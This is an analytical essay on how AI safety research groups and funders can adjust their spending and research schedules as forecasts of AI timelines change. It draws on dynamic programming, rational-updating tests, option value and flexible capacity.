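A researcher can work out whether a book or an eight-year theory project is worth starting under one forecast, but forecasts change. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later once and earlier three times. Anyone who had scheduled research around those dates had to decide each time whether to reschedule it, knowing the next revision was probably only months away.

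### Plans and policies

A fixed plan lists in advance what a group will do each year, while a policy lists what it will do under each forecast it might hold by then. For example, a group with a fixed plan to spend 60% of its budget in the first three years could turn it into a policy by adding that the share will rise to 90% if the forecast chance of AI arriving in those years reaches 30%.

The standard way to calculate a policy is dynamic programming, which starts from the last date that matters and works backwards. It needs a short description of everything that affects the choice, known as the state. Here the state consists of the group's current belief (b), meaning its whole timeline distribution, and the research it has accumulated (R). The best policy satisfies

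V(b, R) = max over x of [ h·Q(R′) + (1 − h)·E V(b′, R′) ]

- **V** is the chance that things go well if the group follows the best policy from now on.
- **x** is the work it chooses for this year, and **R′** is the research it will have at the end of the year as a result.
- **h** is the hazard rate for this year under belief b.
- **Q(R′)** is the chance that things go well if AI arrives when the group has that much research.
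- **E V(b′, R′)** is the average value of next year's position, over all the beliefs b′ the group might hold by then if AI hasn't arrived.

This year's work should be useful if AI arrives this year, and should also leave the group in a good position whatever it forecasts next year. A funder that can save money also has to account for its savings when it plans, and a group that can't easily change direction has to account for last year's work.

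Cook and Corlouer's spending schedules are fixed plans, because they use today's timeline distribution for every later year. Recalculating before each gift, as Dickens recommends, gives a donor much of the benefit of a policy that sets in advance how spending will respond to new forecasts. But each recalculation still leaves out the possibility that the forecast will change again.

The two-period model shows what a policy can add. Suppose a group puts the chance of AI arriving in the early period at 20%, and saved money buys 1.5 times as much research later. The group is waiting for a report on how fast AI research is speeding up. The group sees a one-in-three chance that the report will raise its estimate to 30%, and a two-in-three chance that the report will lower it to 15%.

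| Forecast after the report | Chance | Best share to spend early | Gain over spending 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1/3 | 90% | 0.028 |
| 15% | 2/3 | 45% | 0.008 |

The gains are in the log units of the model's formula. A gain of 0.01 is worth about as much as a 1% larger budget. Responding to the report is worth 0.015 on average, or about 1.5% of the budget, provided the report comes out before the group has spent most of its early money.

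### Why the average change is zero

The group's forecast before the report should equal the average of its possible forecasts afterward, weighted by their probabilities. In this example, one third of 30% plus two thirds of 15% is 20%, which matches the group's earlier forecast. If the average were 25%, the group would already have reason to forecast 25% and shouldn't wait for the report to do so.

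The direction of the next change can still be predictable. The group thinks its forecast will probably fall, but the possible rise is twice as large. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a more extreme case, in which someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They can be almost certain that their confidence will rise by one point, because a 1% chance of a 99-point fall balances the likely rise.

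The same reasoning limits how far people can expect their forecasts to move. Nobody should give more than a one in two chance that their probability for something will ever double, or more than a one in ten chance that it will grow tenfold. A group that gives early arrival a 10% chance can't also think its estimate will probably be 20% next year. If its members expect that, they should raise the forecast now.

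A consistent forecaster should also rarely swing repeatedly between the same two numbers. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rise from 20% to 30% has at most a two-thirds chance of happening, and a fall back to 20% at most a seven-eighths chance, so the chance of ten such round trips is under half a per cent. A forecaster who keeps moving between two numbers is probably reacting to mood or to the last article they read.

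### What a year without AI does to a forecast

Even if a group learns nothing else in a year, it learns whether AI has arrived. Under the front-loaded forecast, AI has an 8% chance of arriving in the first year and a 50% chance of arriving by year 10. If the first year passes without AI, the chance of arrival by year 10 falls to about 46% (42/92). The group can be 92% sure of this fall, but the average over both outcomes is still 50%, because the chance rises to 100% if AI does arrive.

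The chance of arrival within the *next* three years, which matters more for the schedule, can move either way:

| Years passed without AI | Front-loaded forecast | Back-loaded forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 3% |
| 3 | 19% | 7% |
| 5 | 17% | 20% |
| 7 | 14% | 40% |

A group with the back-loaded forecast that applies the two-period rule again after five years should spend 61% of its remaining budget in the next three years, up from 9% at the start. A group with the front-loaded forecast should spend 50%, down from 69%. Both groups could have planned these changes at the start, because neither has changed its views since.

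Medians are especially misleading here because they move later when a year passes without AI. The front-loaded forecast's median starts at the end of year 10 and moves later after the first such year. With a constant hazard rate of 8% a year, the median is always a little over eight years away. A forecaster whose date slips by a year every year may have seen no evidence that AI progress is slower than expected.

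The spread of a forecast can also change more on one side than the other. After the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, a reader asked whether another year of data should make its forecast for an Automated Coder less uncertain. One author replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if timelines lengthened. The remaining probability would then stretch over more years, in which computing power and the number of researchers would grow more slowly. A group that moves its median later should therefore check the early years separately, because they may have lost less probability than the new median suggests.

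### Have forecasters been too slow to change their minds?

Most of the forecasts in this history moved earlier, and some did so several times in a row. That looks like underreaction, with forecasters moving their dates less than the evidence warranted. If they are still underreacting, a planner should assume earlier dates than the published ones.

Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of mistake when estimating the danger from AI. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. He had also given a 65% chance that the necessary AI systems would be built by then, so the 5% implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once he faced such systems. On reflection, he expected that he would put it far higher.

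His remedy is to imagine the evidence in advance. In his example, someone in 2023 thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). If they say 10% when asked for a number, they haven't accounted for the evidence they already expect to see. A research group can do the same with its timeline forecast before a major model release.

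A forecaster can become steadily more worried without making a mistake. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river that probably has a waterfall two miles ahead. There is a 20% chance that a sign after one mile will rule the waterfall out. If the waterfall exists, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers. The passengers' risk of death is 8% at the start and will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears, but the missing sign alone can't raise it to 50%.

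#### A test for movement

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a way to test whether someone changes their mind too much or too little, even if the tester doesn't know what evidence that person saw. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. For a consistent forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

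The report example passes because the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected movement in the forecast. The group starts with a forecast of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. There is a one-third chance that the forecast rises to 0.3, which makes the uncertainty 0.21, and a two-thirds chance that it falls to 0.15, which makes the uncertainty 0.1275. The average uncertainty afterwards is 0.155, so the expected fall is 0.005. The expected movement is the average squared change in the forecast, (1/3 × 0.1²) + (2/3 × 0.05²), which is also 0.005.

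Forecasts move more than uncertainty falls when people overreact to new evidence or forget earlier evidence, and less when people underreact. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved about 20% too much. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others. If AI forecasters are similar, their usual error should be revising their forecasts too much.

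But the test can't show whether AI timeline forecasters have been consistent, because it requires repeated probabilities for one fixed event, and most published histories are of median dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that even the most volatile series of expected values can't rule out a consistent forecaster unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was at each point.

There are also too few suitable probabilities for Augenblick and Rabin's main test, which they recommend only for data with a total movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) of at least 3. Cotra's change from 15% to 35% for transformative AI by 2036 contributes 0.04, and part of that change came from a new definition. In 2026 a researcher at Redwood Research raised the probability of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, which adds about 0.02.

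The test also handles steady drift in one direction poorly. When a probability rises from 15% to 35%, uncertainty grows, so the test counts the change as too much movement, even though the forecaster may have been much too slow to raise the estimate. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one outcome.

A simple alternative is to count how often revisions go in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's last three revisions all moved its forecast earlier, but three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way. Other groups' revisions add little evidence, because those groups were reacting to the same AI systems.

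Even a long run of small changes in one direction can be rational. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless they make a gaffe before election day. Each day without a gaffe raises their chances slightly, so observers revise their forecasts upwards daily until the politician either wins or makes a gaffe. One reader of Carlsmith's essay made a related point about processes that change slowly, citing research on why financial markets' interest-rate forecasts seem to change predictably. Someone gradually learning how fast AI progresses may revise in the same direction for years, and that direction will look obvious only in hindsight.

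#### Evidence from shorter forecasts

Forecasts that have already come due are better evidence, and most of those that Todd reviewed were too slow. Todd's habit of assuming a rate between the old trend and the faster new one isn't necessarily an error. If both trends are equally likely to continue, a forecast halfway between them is sensible, and the forecaster knows that it will have to move but not which way. But Todd admits to two mistakes, giving too little weight to further acceleration and misreading AI systems' scores on difficult tests. A rise from 2% to 4% was as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Todd writes that the forecasts became more accurate once such mistakes were corrected at the end of 2025.

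*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. This may explain how forecasters can both overreact to some news and respond too little to other news. A single disappointing model is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, while two years of faster progress across many tests is much stronger evidence. If AI forecasters behave like other people, they will revise their forecasts too much after the disappointing model and too little after the sustained progress.

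So forecasters probably underreacted somewhat before 2026, but that is a poor reason to take a few more years off today's forecasts. Those who were too slow have seen their mistakes, and some have already made large changes. Carlsmith warns against overcorrecting, for instance by going from 95% to 100% just to avoid another predictable rise. He also thinks that people shouldn't keep an old number to look consistent, and that if it was simply wrong, it is better to say "oops" and change it.

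### How large a change is worth acting on?

Suppose that a group spends 30% of its budget early, which is best for a 10% chance of early arrival if saved money buys 1.5 times as much research. The chance then rises:

| New chance of early arrival | Best share to spend early | Gain over staying at 30% | Equivalent increase in budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 36% | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 15% | 45% | 0.012 | 1.2% |
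| 20% | 60% | 0.044 | 4.5% |
| 30% | 90% | 0.154 | 17% |

Revising the schedule after a ten-point rise in the forecast gains about twenty times as much as revising it after a two-point rise, although the rise is only five times as large. This is because the loss from a wrong schedule grows roughly with the square of the error. Near the best schedule, moving a little money from late to early research helps about as much if AI comes early as it hurts if AI comes late, so a small error does almost no harm.

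Changing a schedule also causes losses, because staff have to learn new subjects, half-finished projects lose their value, and some people leave. If these losses equal 1% of the budget, the group should keep its schedule as long as the chance of early arrival stays within a "band of inaction" between about 6% and 14.5%. If they equal 4% of the budget, the band runs from a little under 3% to 19.5%, so losses four times as large make the band only about twice as wide.

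The group has to measure the band from the forecast on which it built its present schedule. If it compares each new forecast only with the previous one, the forecast could rise from 10% to 12%, 14% and then 16% without the group ever changing its schedule, because revising for any one step gains only about 0.002. Revising for the whole rise gains 0.017, which is more than the group loses by changing the schedule.

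The band should be wider just before important news. Suppose the forecast has reached 16% and changing the schedule loses 0.01, but the forecast will move to either 10% or 22%, with equal probability, after a report due in three months. If the gain of 0.017 from changing builds up evenly over a three-year early period, waiting three months loses about 0.0014, but the even chance of avoiding an unnecessary change is worth 0.005. The group should therefore wait for the report, though it should change now if it expects no such news.

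Inaction bands could also explain, without assuming bias, why some organisations sped up when forecasts shortened but didn't slow down when they lengthened. In the report example, the forecast could rise from 20% to 30% or fall to 15%. If changing the schedule costs 1% of the budget (0.01), the gain from acting on the rise (0.028) exceeds the cost, but the gain from acting on the fall (0.008) doesn't. An organisation that responds only to the rise could therefore be unbiased, as long as it would also act on a large fall.

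### Cook's study of wrong forecasts

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (December 2022), Cook used the larger spending model described earlier to examine how much a funder gains by correcting its forecast. The study considers two possible timeline distributions. The short one has a median of 2027, with half its probability between 2025 and 2030. The medium one, based on Metaculus, has a median of 2039, with half its probability between 2030 and 2060.

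A funder gives some credence to each. With equal credence, its combined median is 2030. Cook found the best schedule for one level of credence, changed the credence, and compared the old schedule with the best new one. The chance of success, discounted for later dates, was calculated with the new credence in both cases. These are Cook's results for problems of medium difficulty, when a funder goes from near certainty in one distribution to near certainty in the other:

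| Model | Correction | Old schedule | New schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | medium to short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Spending money | short to medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Building or using capacity | medium to short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Building or using capacity | short to medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

The summary at the top of the same study instead gives a 40% gain for going from medium to short timelines and a 20% gain for going from short to medium. Cook seems to have swapped the directions and rounded 35% up. The detailed results are more trustworthy because their percentages can be calculated from the chances of success beside them. They also match Cook's discussion, in which the largest gains go to people who are very confident of short timelines but wrong.

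If a funder wrongly expects AI to arrive soon, it spends money that could have grown and can't get it back. The loss was greatest when the problem was hard. When the problem was easy, the funder did fairly well on almost any schedule.

Cook thought this mistake would do less damage in practice, because much urgent work also teaches skills that remain useful later. Funders in 2022 were also spending so little that they should have spent more even on medium timelines. Since others had neglected the urgent work, someone newly convinced of short timelines could probably do more good than one would expect from the 20%. That argument is weaker now that funding has grown so much.

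A funder gained little or nothing by shifting its credence between the two distributions by less than ten points, and one that already gave them roughly equal credence gained very little even by moving from 40% to 60%. The probability of AI by a given date changes by far fewer points than the credence does. The short distribution puts 75% of its probability before about 2030 and the medium one 25%, so moving ten points of credence between them changes the chance of AI by 2030 by only five points.

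In the two-period example, a rise in the chance of early arrival from 40% to 60% doesn't change the schedule either, because the group should already be spending everything early.

All the estimated gains are probably too high for a real organisation. Cook judged each correction by the funder's new belief, so the gain disappears if the new belief is the wrong one. The study also leaves out the cost of changing course, and Cook expected smaller gains from the version of the model that allows for uncertain inputs.

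### Three practical rules

A safety organisation is unlikely to have time to solve a dynamic programme when it revises its schedule, but it can use simpler rules. The forecast revisions of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how those rules would have performed.

#### Fixed review dates

A group can reconsider its schedule every January, or every quarter, and ignore new forecasts in between. This saves time and stops people from reacting to every product launch.

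In January 2026, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian news report, quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that many people had pushed their timelines back over the past year after realising how uneven AI's performance was. At that point, the AI Futures Project expected superintelligence in about 2034. A group that reviewed its schedule only that January would have kept these later dates all year, while the forecasters shortened their timelines in April, August and November.

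Quarterly reviews would have caught the April 2026 change, but could also have led to needless work. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, late 2029 in December 2025 and mid-2028 in April 2026. (The first figure may refer to a slightly different milestone.) A group that followed every revision would have reorganised twice within a few months and returned to roughly its original schedule. An inaction band, a range within which forecast changes don't trigger a revision, might have prevented this.

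The forecasters themselves haven't kept to fixed dates for their updates. In April, the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. Its second-quarter update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, didn't appear until 16 August because the team had been busy with other publications and changes to its model. The next came on 10 November, before the year-end date a quarterly schedule would suggest, because METR's report on Anthropic warranted an earlier update.

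#### Triggers tied to measured abilities

A group can instead decide in advance to change its schedule when AI passes a particular test. untanglerfish wanted 80,000 Hours to make this kind of commitment, though for slow progress rather than fast.

A trigger for faster work based on AI's measured abilities would have worked well in late 2025, when forecasters reversed direction and moved their dates later. Those abilities kept growing, so a group using the trigger would have had no reason to slow down then or to reverse course in April. Suppose the group had chosen an 80% time horizon of three hours, which most LEAP panelists expected by the end of 2026. AI reached it in April, about eight months earlier than those panelists had expected, and the group would have switched to more urgent work then.

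The same trigger would not have helped in November because it had already fired. A second one set at a much longer horizon might not have worked either, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The new evidence was about the pace of research inside one company, which a test of task length doesn't measure.

Choosing the right level is also hard, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the necessary coding uplift is less uncertain but harder to measure. Company revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

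Comparing events with a detailed scenario avoids relying on a single number. In April the AI Futures Project thought the world was moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in August about 70–90% as fast. But in November Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The other measures can't all have caught up so quickly, so a trigger based on the average might have missed the speed-up from AI, which mattered most.

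Some measures are bad. The scenario predicted how much the public would care about AI, but the survey chosen to track this prediction showed no progress. The forecasters still thought that AI had become much more prominent, and wondered whether they should have picked another measure. A group that relies on triggers should therefore use several, and set a date to review them if none has fired by then.

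#### Moving part of the way

The third rule is to make only part of the schedule change that the new forecast implies. A perfectly consistent forecaster wouldn't need this rule, because their forecast would already allow for the chance that it will reverse, but real forecasters are less consistent. The researcher at Redwood Research called the new estimates "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they might change with more thought alone. Another forecaster, commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update, placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then took this back after looking at their numbers more closely.

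Suppose a group takes the Redwood estimate for AI research automation as its chance of early arrival, and rounds it to a rise from 15% to 30%. The two-period rule would raise its early spending from 45% to 90%. Here is what it would gain by moving halfway or all the way:

| Early spending | Gain if 30% is right | Gain if the right figure is 22.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 67.5% (halfway) | 0.057 | 0.020 |
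| 90% (all the way) | 0.072 | 0.005 |

If the new forecast is right, moving halfway gives the group nearly four fifths of the gain from moving all the way. If half of the rise was noise, moving halfway gains about four times as much. Gradual change also suits work that gets harder when rushed. For example, a group can usually hire three people a year more easily than nine at once.

Partial revision works badly for changes that can't be made gradually. MIRI, for example, couldn't keep research as its main purpose while replacing it with policy work. A fixed cost, such as the cost of closing a programme, is a reason to wait until the forecast moves outside a set range and then make the whole change at once.

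Moving the planning date only halfway to each new forecast would have softened the reversal of 2025 and 2026. A group following Kokotajlo's dates would have moved its planning date less than a year later in December, then part of the way back in April. In November, moving halfway would have been too slow if the new forecast was right, because the midpoint between Kokotajlo's August median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (the end of 2028) and the new forecast of 2027 is roughly the spring of 2028, later than any of the authors then expected.

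#### Combining them

| Rule | Later dates, December 2025 | Earlier dates, April 2026 | Earlier dates, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every January | Slows down in January | No change until January 2027 | No change until January 2027 |
| Review every quarter, no band | Slows down in January | Speeds up again | Speeds up at the next review |
| Trigger at a three-hour 80% horizon | No change | Speeds up | No further change |
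| Move halfway at each revision | Slows down a little | Mostly recovers | Speeds up, but only partly |

Quarterly reviews with an inaction band, plus an extra review after a few kinds of major evidence, would probably have done better than any one of these alone. The band might have kept the group from slowing down in December, the group would have noticed the faster progress at its April review, and METR's report would have led to an extra review in November. But it is easy to design a good rule after seeing the events, and this example covers only a few revisions by one small team of forecasters.

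Extra reviews also tend to rely on hurried work. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. A group that holds an extra review soon after such a forecast could start with steps that are easy to undo, such as delaying a five-year appointment by a month, and decide on the rest once others have checked the numbers.

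## What is it worth to keep research capacity flexible?

A group can follow a rule for revising its schedule only if it can reassign its people and money. Flexible capacity means money, people, computing power or skills that a group can easily shift between near-term and long-horizon work. The group usually gives something up to have it, for instance by hiring people who know several subjects fairly well instead of people who know one very well. In return it gets option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open until it knows more.

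### Wild land and factories

Economists first worked out option value for environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry from the same year are about irreversible choices, such as building on wild land. Suppose the owner of such land can build now or wait a year, by which time it will be clear what the land is worth built on and what it is worth wild. An owner who builds now gives up the chance to choose with that knowledge.

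In a later comparison of theories, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula that amounts to:

option value = E[max(B_built, B_wild)] − max(E[B_built], E[B_wild])

Each B is next year's benefit from the land in one state, and E is the average over everything the owner might learn. The first term is what the owner gets by learning before choosing, and the second is what the owner gets by choosing now. The difference can't be negative, because the owner can ignore any news that isn't useful. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had just used the average values.

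Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In an invented example of the form they used, a factory costs $100 million and would earn $10 million this year. From next year it will earn either $15 million or $5 million a year forever, with equal probability, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year. If the company builds now, the factory is worth $110 million on average, for an expected profit of $10 million. If it waits a year and builds only if earnings turn out high, its expected profit is $29.5 million in today's money. Waiting is worth $19.5 million more, even though building now would also be profitable.

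Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that the environmental and business theories, which Fisher had concluded were equivalent, measure slightly different things. The environmental version measures the value of what someone learns by waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's business version measures the net value of waiting, which is the value of learning minus the loss from delay. In the factory example, a company that waited a year and learned nothing would expect $9.1 million, so learning is worth about $20.5 million. The delay loses $0.9 million, so the net value of waiting is $19.5 million. Research groups can lose far more by waiting, so for them the loss matters as much as the learning.

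The OECD names three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, a commitment that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn more. The information also has to come in time to act on. Bernanke (1980) argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that companies should invest only when deferring a project would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), it was sometimes best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its costs.

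### A team that chooses later

Suppose that early and late arrival of transformative AI are equally likely, and that a team's work is worth the following:

| Kind of team | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Long-horizon | 0 | 12 | 6 |

If the team has to commit now, its best choice is near-term work, with an expected value of 7. A flexible team can wait for a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether it predicts early or late arrival. If the forecast is for early arrival, the team does near-term work, with an expected value of 8.8 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4). If it is for late arrival, the team does long-horizon work, with an expected value of 9.6 (0.8 × 12). Both forecasts are equally likely, so the average is 9.2 and the option value is 2.2 (9.2 − 7).

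Flexibility is worth having if it costs the team less than 24% of its output, since 76% of 9.2 is about 7. The limit depends heavily on the forecast:

| Reliability of the forecast | Flexible team's average | Most output worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 55% or less | 7 | none |
| 60% | 7.4 | 5% |
| 70% | 8.3 | 16% |
| 80% | 9.2 | 24% |
| 100% | 11 | 36% |

A 55% reliable forecast is useless because it would never change the team's choice. For the same reason, teams that are already confident gain little from flexibility. A team that puts the chance of early arrival at 80% would lower that estimate only to 50% after an 80% reliable forecast of late arrival. Near-term work is still better at 50%, so this team should commit to it now.

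### How research differs from a share option

A research team that delays committing to a project is in a worse position than someone who holds an option to buy a share, because waiting harms the team's research, the team doesn't know when its chance to act will end, and it can't act within seconds.

AI may arrive before the team has chosen. Suppose a fifth of early arrivals come before the forecast, when a team that has only waited has nothing to offer. The team's average output then falls from 9.2 to 8.4. Starting late also harms long-horizon work, because later steps build on earlier ones and people need time to retrain. If the delay cuts the value of that work from 12 to 9, the average falls further, to 7.2. Flexibility is then worth less than 3% of the team's output, even though the forecast is as reliable as before.

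The team can recover much of this by doing near-term work while it waits. If that work is useful from the start, the average rises to 8.2, and the ability to switch is worth giving up almost 15% of the team's output.

Waiting also doesn't resolve every uncertainty. Fisher stresses that postponing has value only because the decision-maker learns in the meantime, but often the only way to learn whether a research programme will work is to try it. MIRI learned that its 2017 project was failing by working on it for about three years. A team that waited those three years would have learned something about when AI will arrive, but not whether the project's theory was any good.

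### What would a late warning be worth?

The most valuable forecast would be a reliable warning shortly before AGI arrived. Cook and Corlouer's spending model can include such a warning, which they call a fire alarm. After the alarm, the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and spends part of its savings on last-minute research and influence.

With six months' warning, during which the funder spends 10% of its money, the discounted chance of success was 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20% spent, it was 56% higher. The funder spends twice as large a share in the longer case, so the results don't isolate the value of the extra six months.

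In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best schedule for a funder that counts on a warning is to spend faster beforehand rather than save more for it. They note that this may be unexpected but don't explain it. Two of their assumptions probably account for it. The first is that money buys very little after the warning, with exponents of 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence, so a reserve ten times as large would buy only about 12% more research and 26% more influence. The second is that doubling the research done before the warning raises research output in the last months, after the warning, by 23%.

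Cook's later version, which uses random inputs, suggests the opposite. It assumes money is as effective after the warning as before it, and Cook expected the best spending schedule to be faster without a warning. So whether to save for a warning depends on how effective money will be after the warning comes.

Cook and Corlouer list reasons on both sides. After a warning, people might panic, the most useful work might have to happen inside secure company laboratories, and researchers might care less about money if they thought AGI was close. But people would also have a clearer idea of what AGI looked like, funders could carry out plans they had prepared, and more people would take safety seriously. Cook and Corlouer guessed that funders could spend only about a tenth of their money in time, partly because investments take time to sell and partly because funders might doubt that the warning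 was real. This guess is the model's only allowance for false alarms.

### Is such a warning likely?

Recent forecasts give little reason to expect that anyone can predict an exact date six months ahead. AI's progress in mathematics is a useful test because the milestone was clear and several groups had forecast it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert on its panel of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which is about 4% a year if spread evenly. In June 2026, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 and only a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030.

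According to Understanding AI, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, and released it in November 2026. The proof may not settle the Metaculus question, which requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, but it easily meets the panel's looser condition. Anyone who had waited for these forecasts to shorten before acting would have had no warning.

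The speed-up at Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project just as much. METR's report on the speed-up was a kind of warning, but it was too vague to bring Erdil and Kokotajlo close to agreement on how soon superhuman AI might arrive.

Vague warnings still have some value, and past revisions give a rough idea of how much. Cotra's change from 15% to 35% for transformative AI by 2036 roughly tripled the odds. Evidence that strong would move a team from even odds to about 75%, the same as a forecast that is 75% reliable. The Redwood researcher's rise from 15% to a little under 30% corresponds to about 70%. In the team example, forecasts this reliable justify giving up 16–20% of output to stay flexible. But these revisions were unusually large, and part of Cotra's came from a new definition. The news in an ordinary year probably justifies giving up much less, perhaps closer to the 5% justified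 by a 60% reliable forecast.

### Cash reserves

Money seems to be the most flexible resource, and Ord recommended building it up early. But he also thought it would obviously be wrong to hoard research labour or other resources until the last possible year.

The essay *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't. New researchers need time to get oriented, and organisations need years to earn the trust of officials and AI companies. Good projects also often wait three to six months for a funding decision. A funder that slow would use up half or all of a six-month warning before paying out any money. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's institute in twelve days, which shows that funders can act much faster, at least for a grant they badly want to make.

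Money is also tied to particular uses. Most American money for AI safety is tax-deductible, so charities can spend only a limited part of it on lobbying. Direct gifts to political campaigns are capped at $7,000 per donor. According to the essay, METR can't accept money from the OpenAI Foundation, because an evaluator has to be independent of the companies it assesses. A large reserve held by one funder may therefore be unusable for the project that turns out to matter.

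A reserve is most valuable when money will be scarce later, but a great deal of money now seems to be on its way. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That money is for all causes, but a small part of it would exceed the $1.78 billion that AI safety's main funders expected to give in 2026. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, argued that smaller donors' money is worth more now if the charities they support will receive a lot next year, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions*. Coefficient Giving had already told other donors in October 2025 that they had a narrow window in which their money could have an outsized effect.

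The promised money could still come too late. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion without saying when it will spend it. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, says in KSL's report that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The historian Benjamin Soskis adds that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away. If the new donors are slow, existing funders will have to pay for most of the work in the next year or two, which is another reason to spend now.

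Donors can move money between years without holding cash. The essay suggests that Anthropic employees borrow against gifts they plan to make later. Two donors can also swap, with one giving to AI safety now and the other giving later to the first donor's preferred cause. Both arrangements make future money available now, which a reserve can't do.

The argument against reserves is weaker for the research groups themselves. A group with a year's running costs in the bank can hire someone or start a project as soon as the outlook changes, without waiting months for a funder. It can also survive the loss of a donor. The head of one animal charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, a lesson many of them took from FTX's collapse.

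### Computing power

A funder can increase a budget for computing power far faster than it can train people. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a proposal by a member of Apollo Research, uses this to design a grant in stages:

| Stage | Grant | Share for computing or running the automated system | What the group must show to get the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million over a year | $3 million | Spending more on the system produces more safety |
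| 2 | $14 million | $10 million | This still holds with much more spending |
| 3 | $108 million | $100 million | |

The funder and the group agree in advance what evidence will trigger the next stage, so the last stage could follow the second within a few months. At each stage the funder pays for information before making the bigger commitment, much as the company in the factory example waits a year before building.

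Suppose that one project in four passes the first stage, and half of those pass the second. The funder then spends an average of $22 million per project (5 + 0.25 × 14 + 0.125 × 108), compared with $127 million if it commits the full amount at the start. It can therefore try almost six times as many ideas with the same budget.

The saving depends on the test between stages. A group that knows which number will release $100 million has a strong incentive to improve that number rather than safety. The proposal acknowledges that this could happen and recommends ending a programme whose measures keep failing in this way. The design works best where progress is easy to count, and the proposal predicts that many early grants for automated conceptual research will fail. Computing power is therefore easy to move between near-term projects but, for now, harder to turn into the theory that long-horizon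 work often needs.

Research groups need access to computers as well as money, as the experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team showed. A group that rents its own computers doesn't depend on a company's promise to provide them, though it may have to pay much more if demand surges.

### Can researchers change subject?

The ten researchers would be very flexible if each could move from theory to testing and back. Evidence from other sciences suggests that such moves are expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to measure how scientists respond to funding for particular topics. It took substantial funding to get a scientist to change topic even slightly. The extra cost may still have been worthwhile, because the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists.

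When scientists change subjects, their work tends to have less impact the further they move from their earlier subject, a pattern researchers call the pivot penalty. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data behind this finding but lists other possible explanations, such as changes in what journals want and rewards that come later. It also argues that the study should have looked more closely at the benefits of changing subjects.

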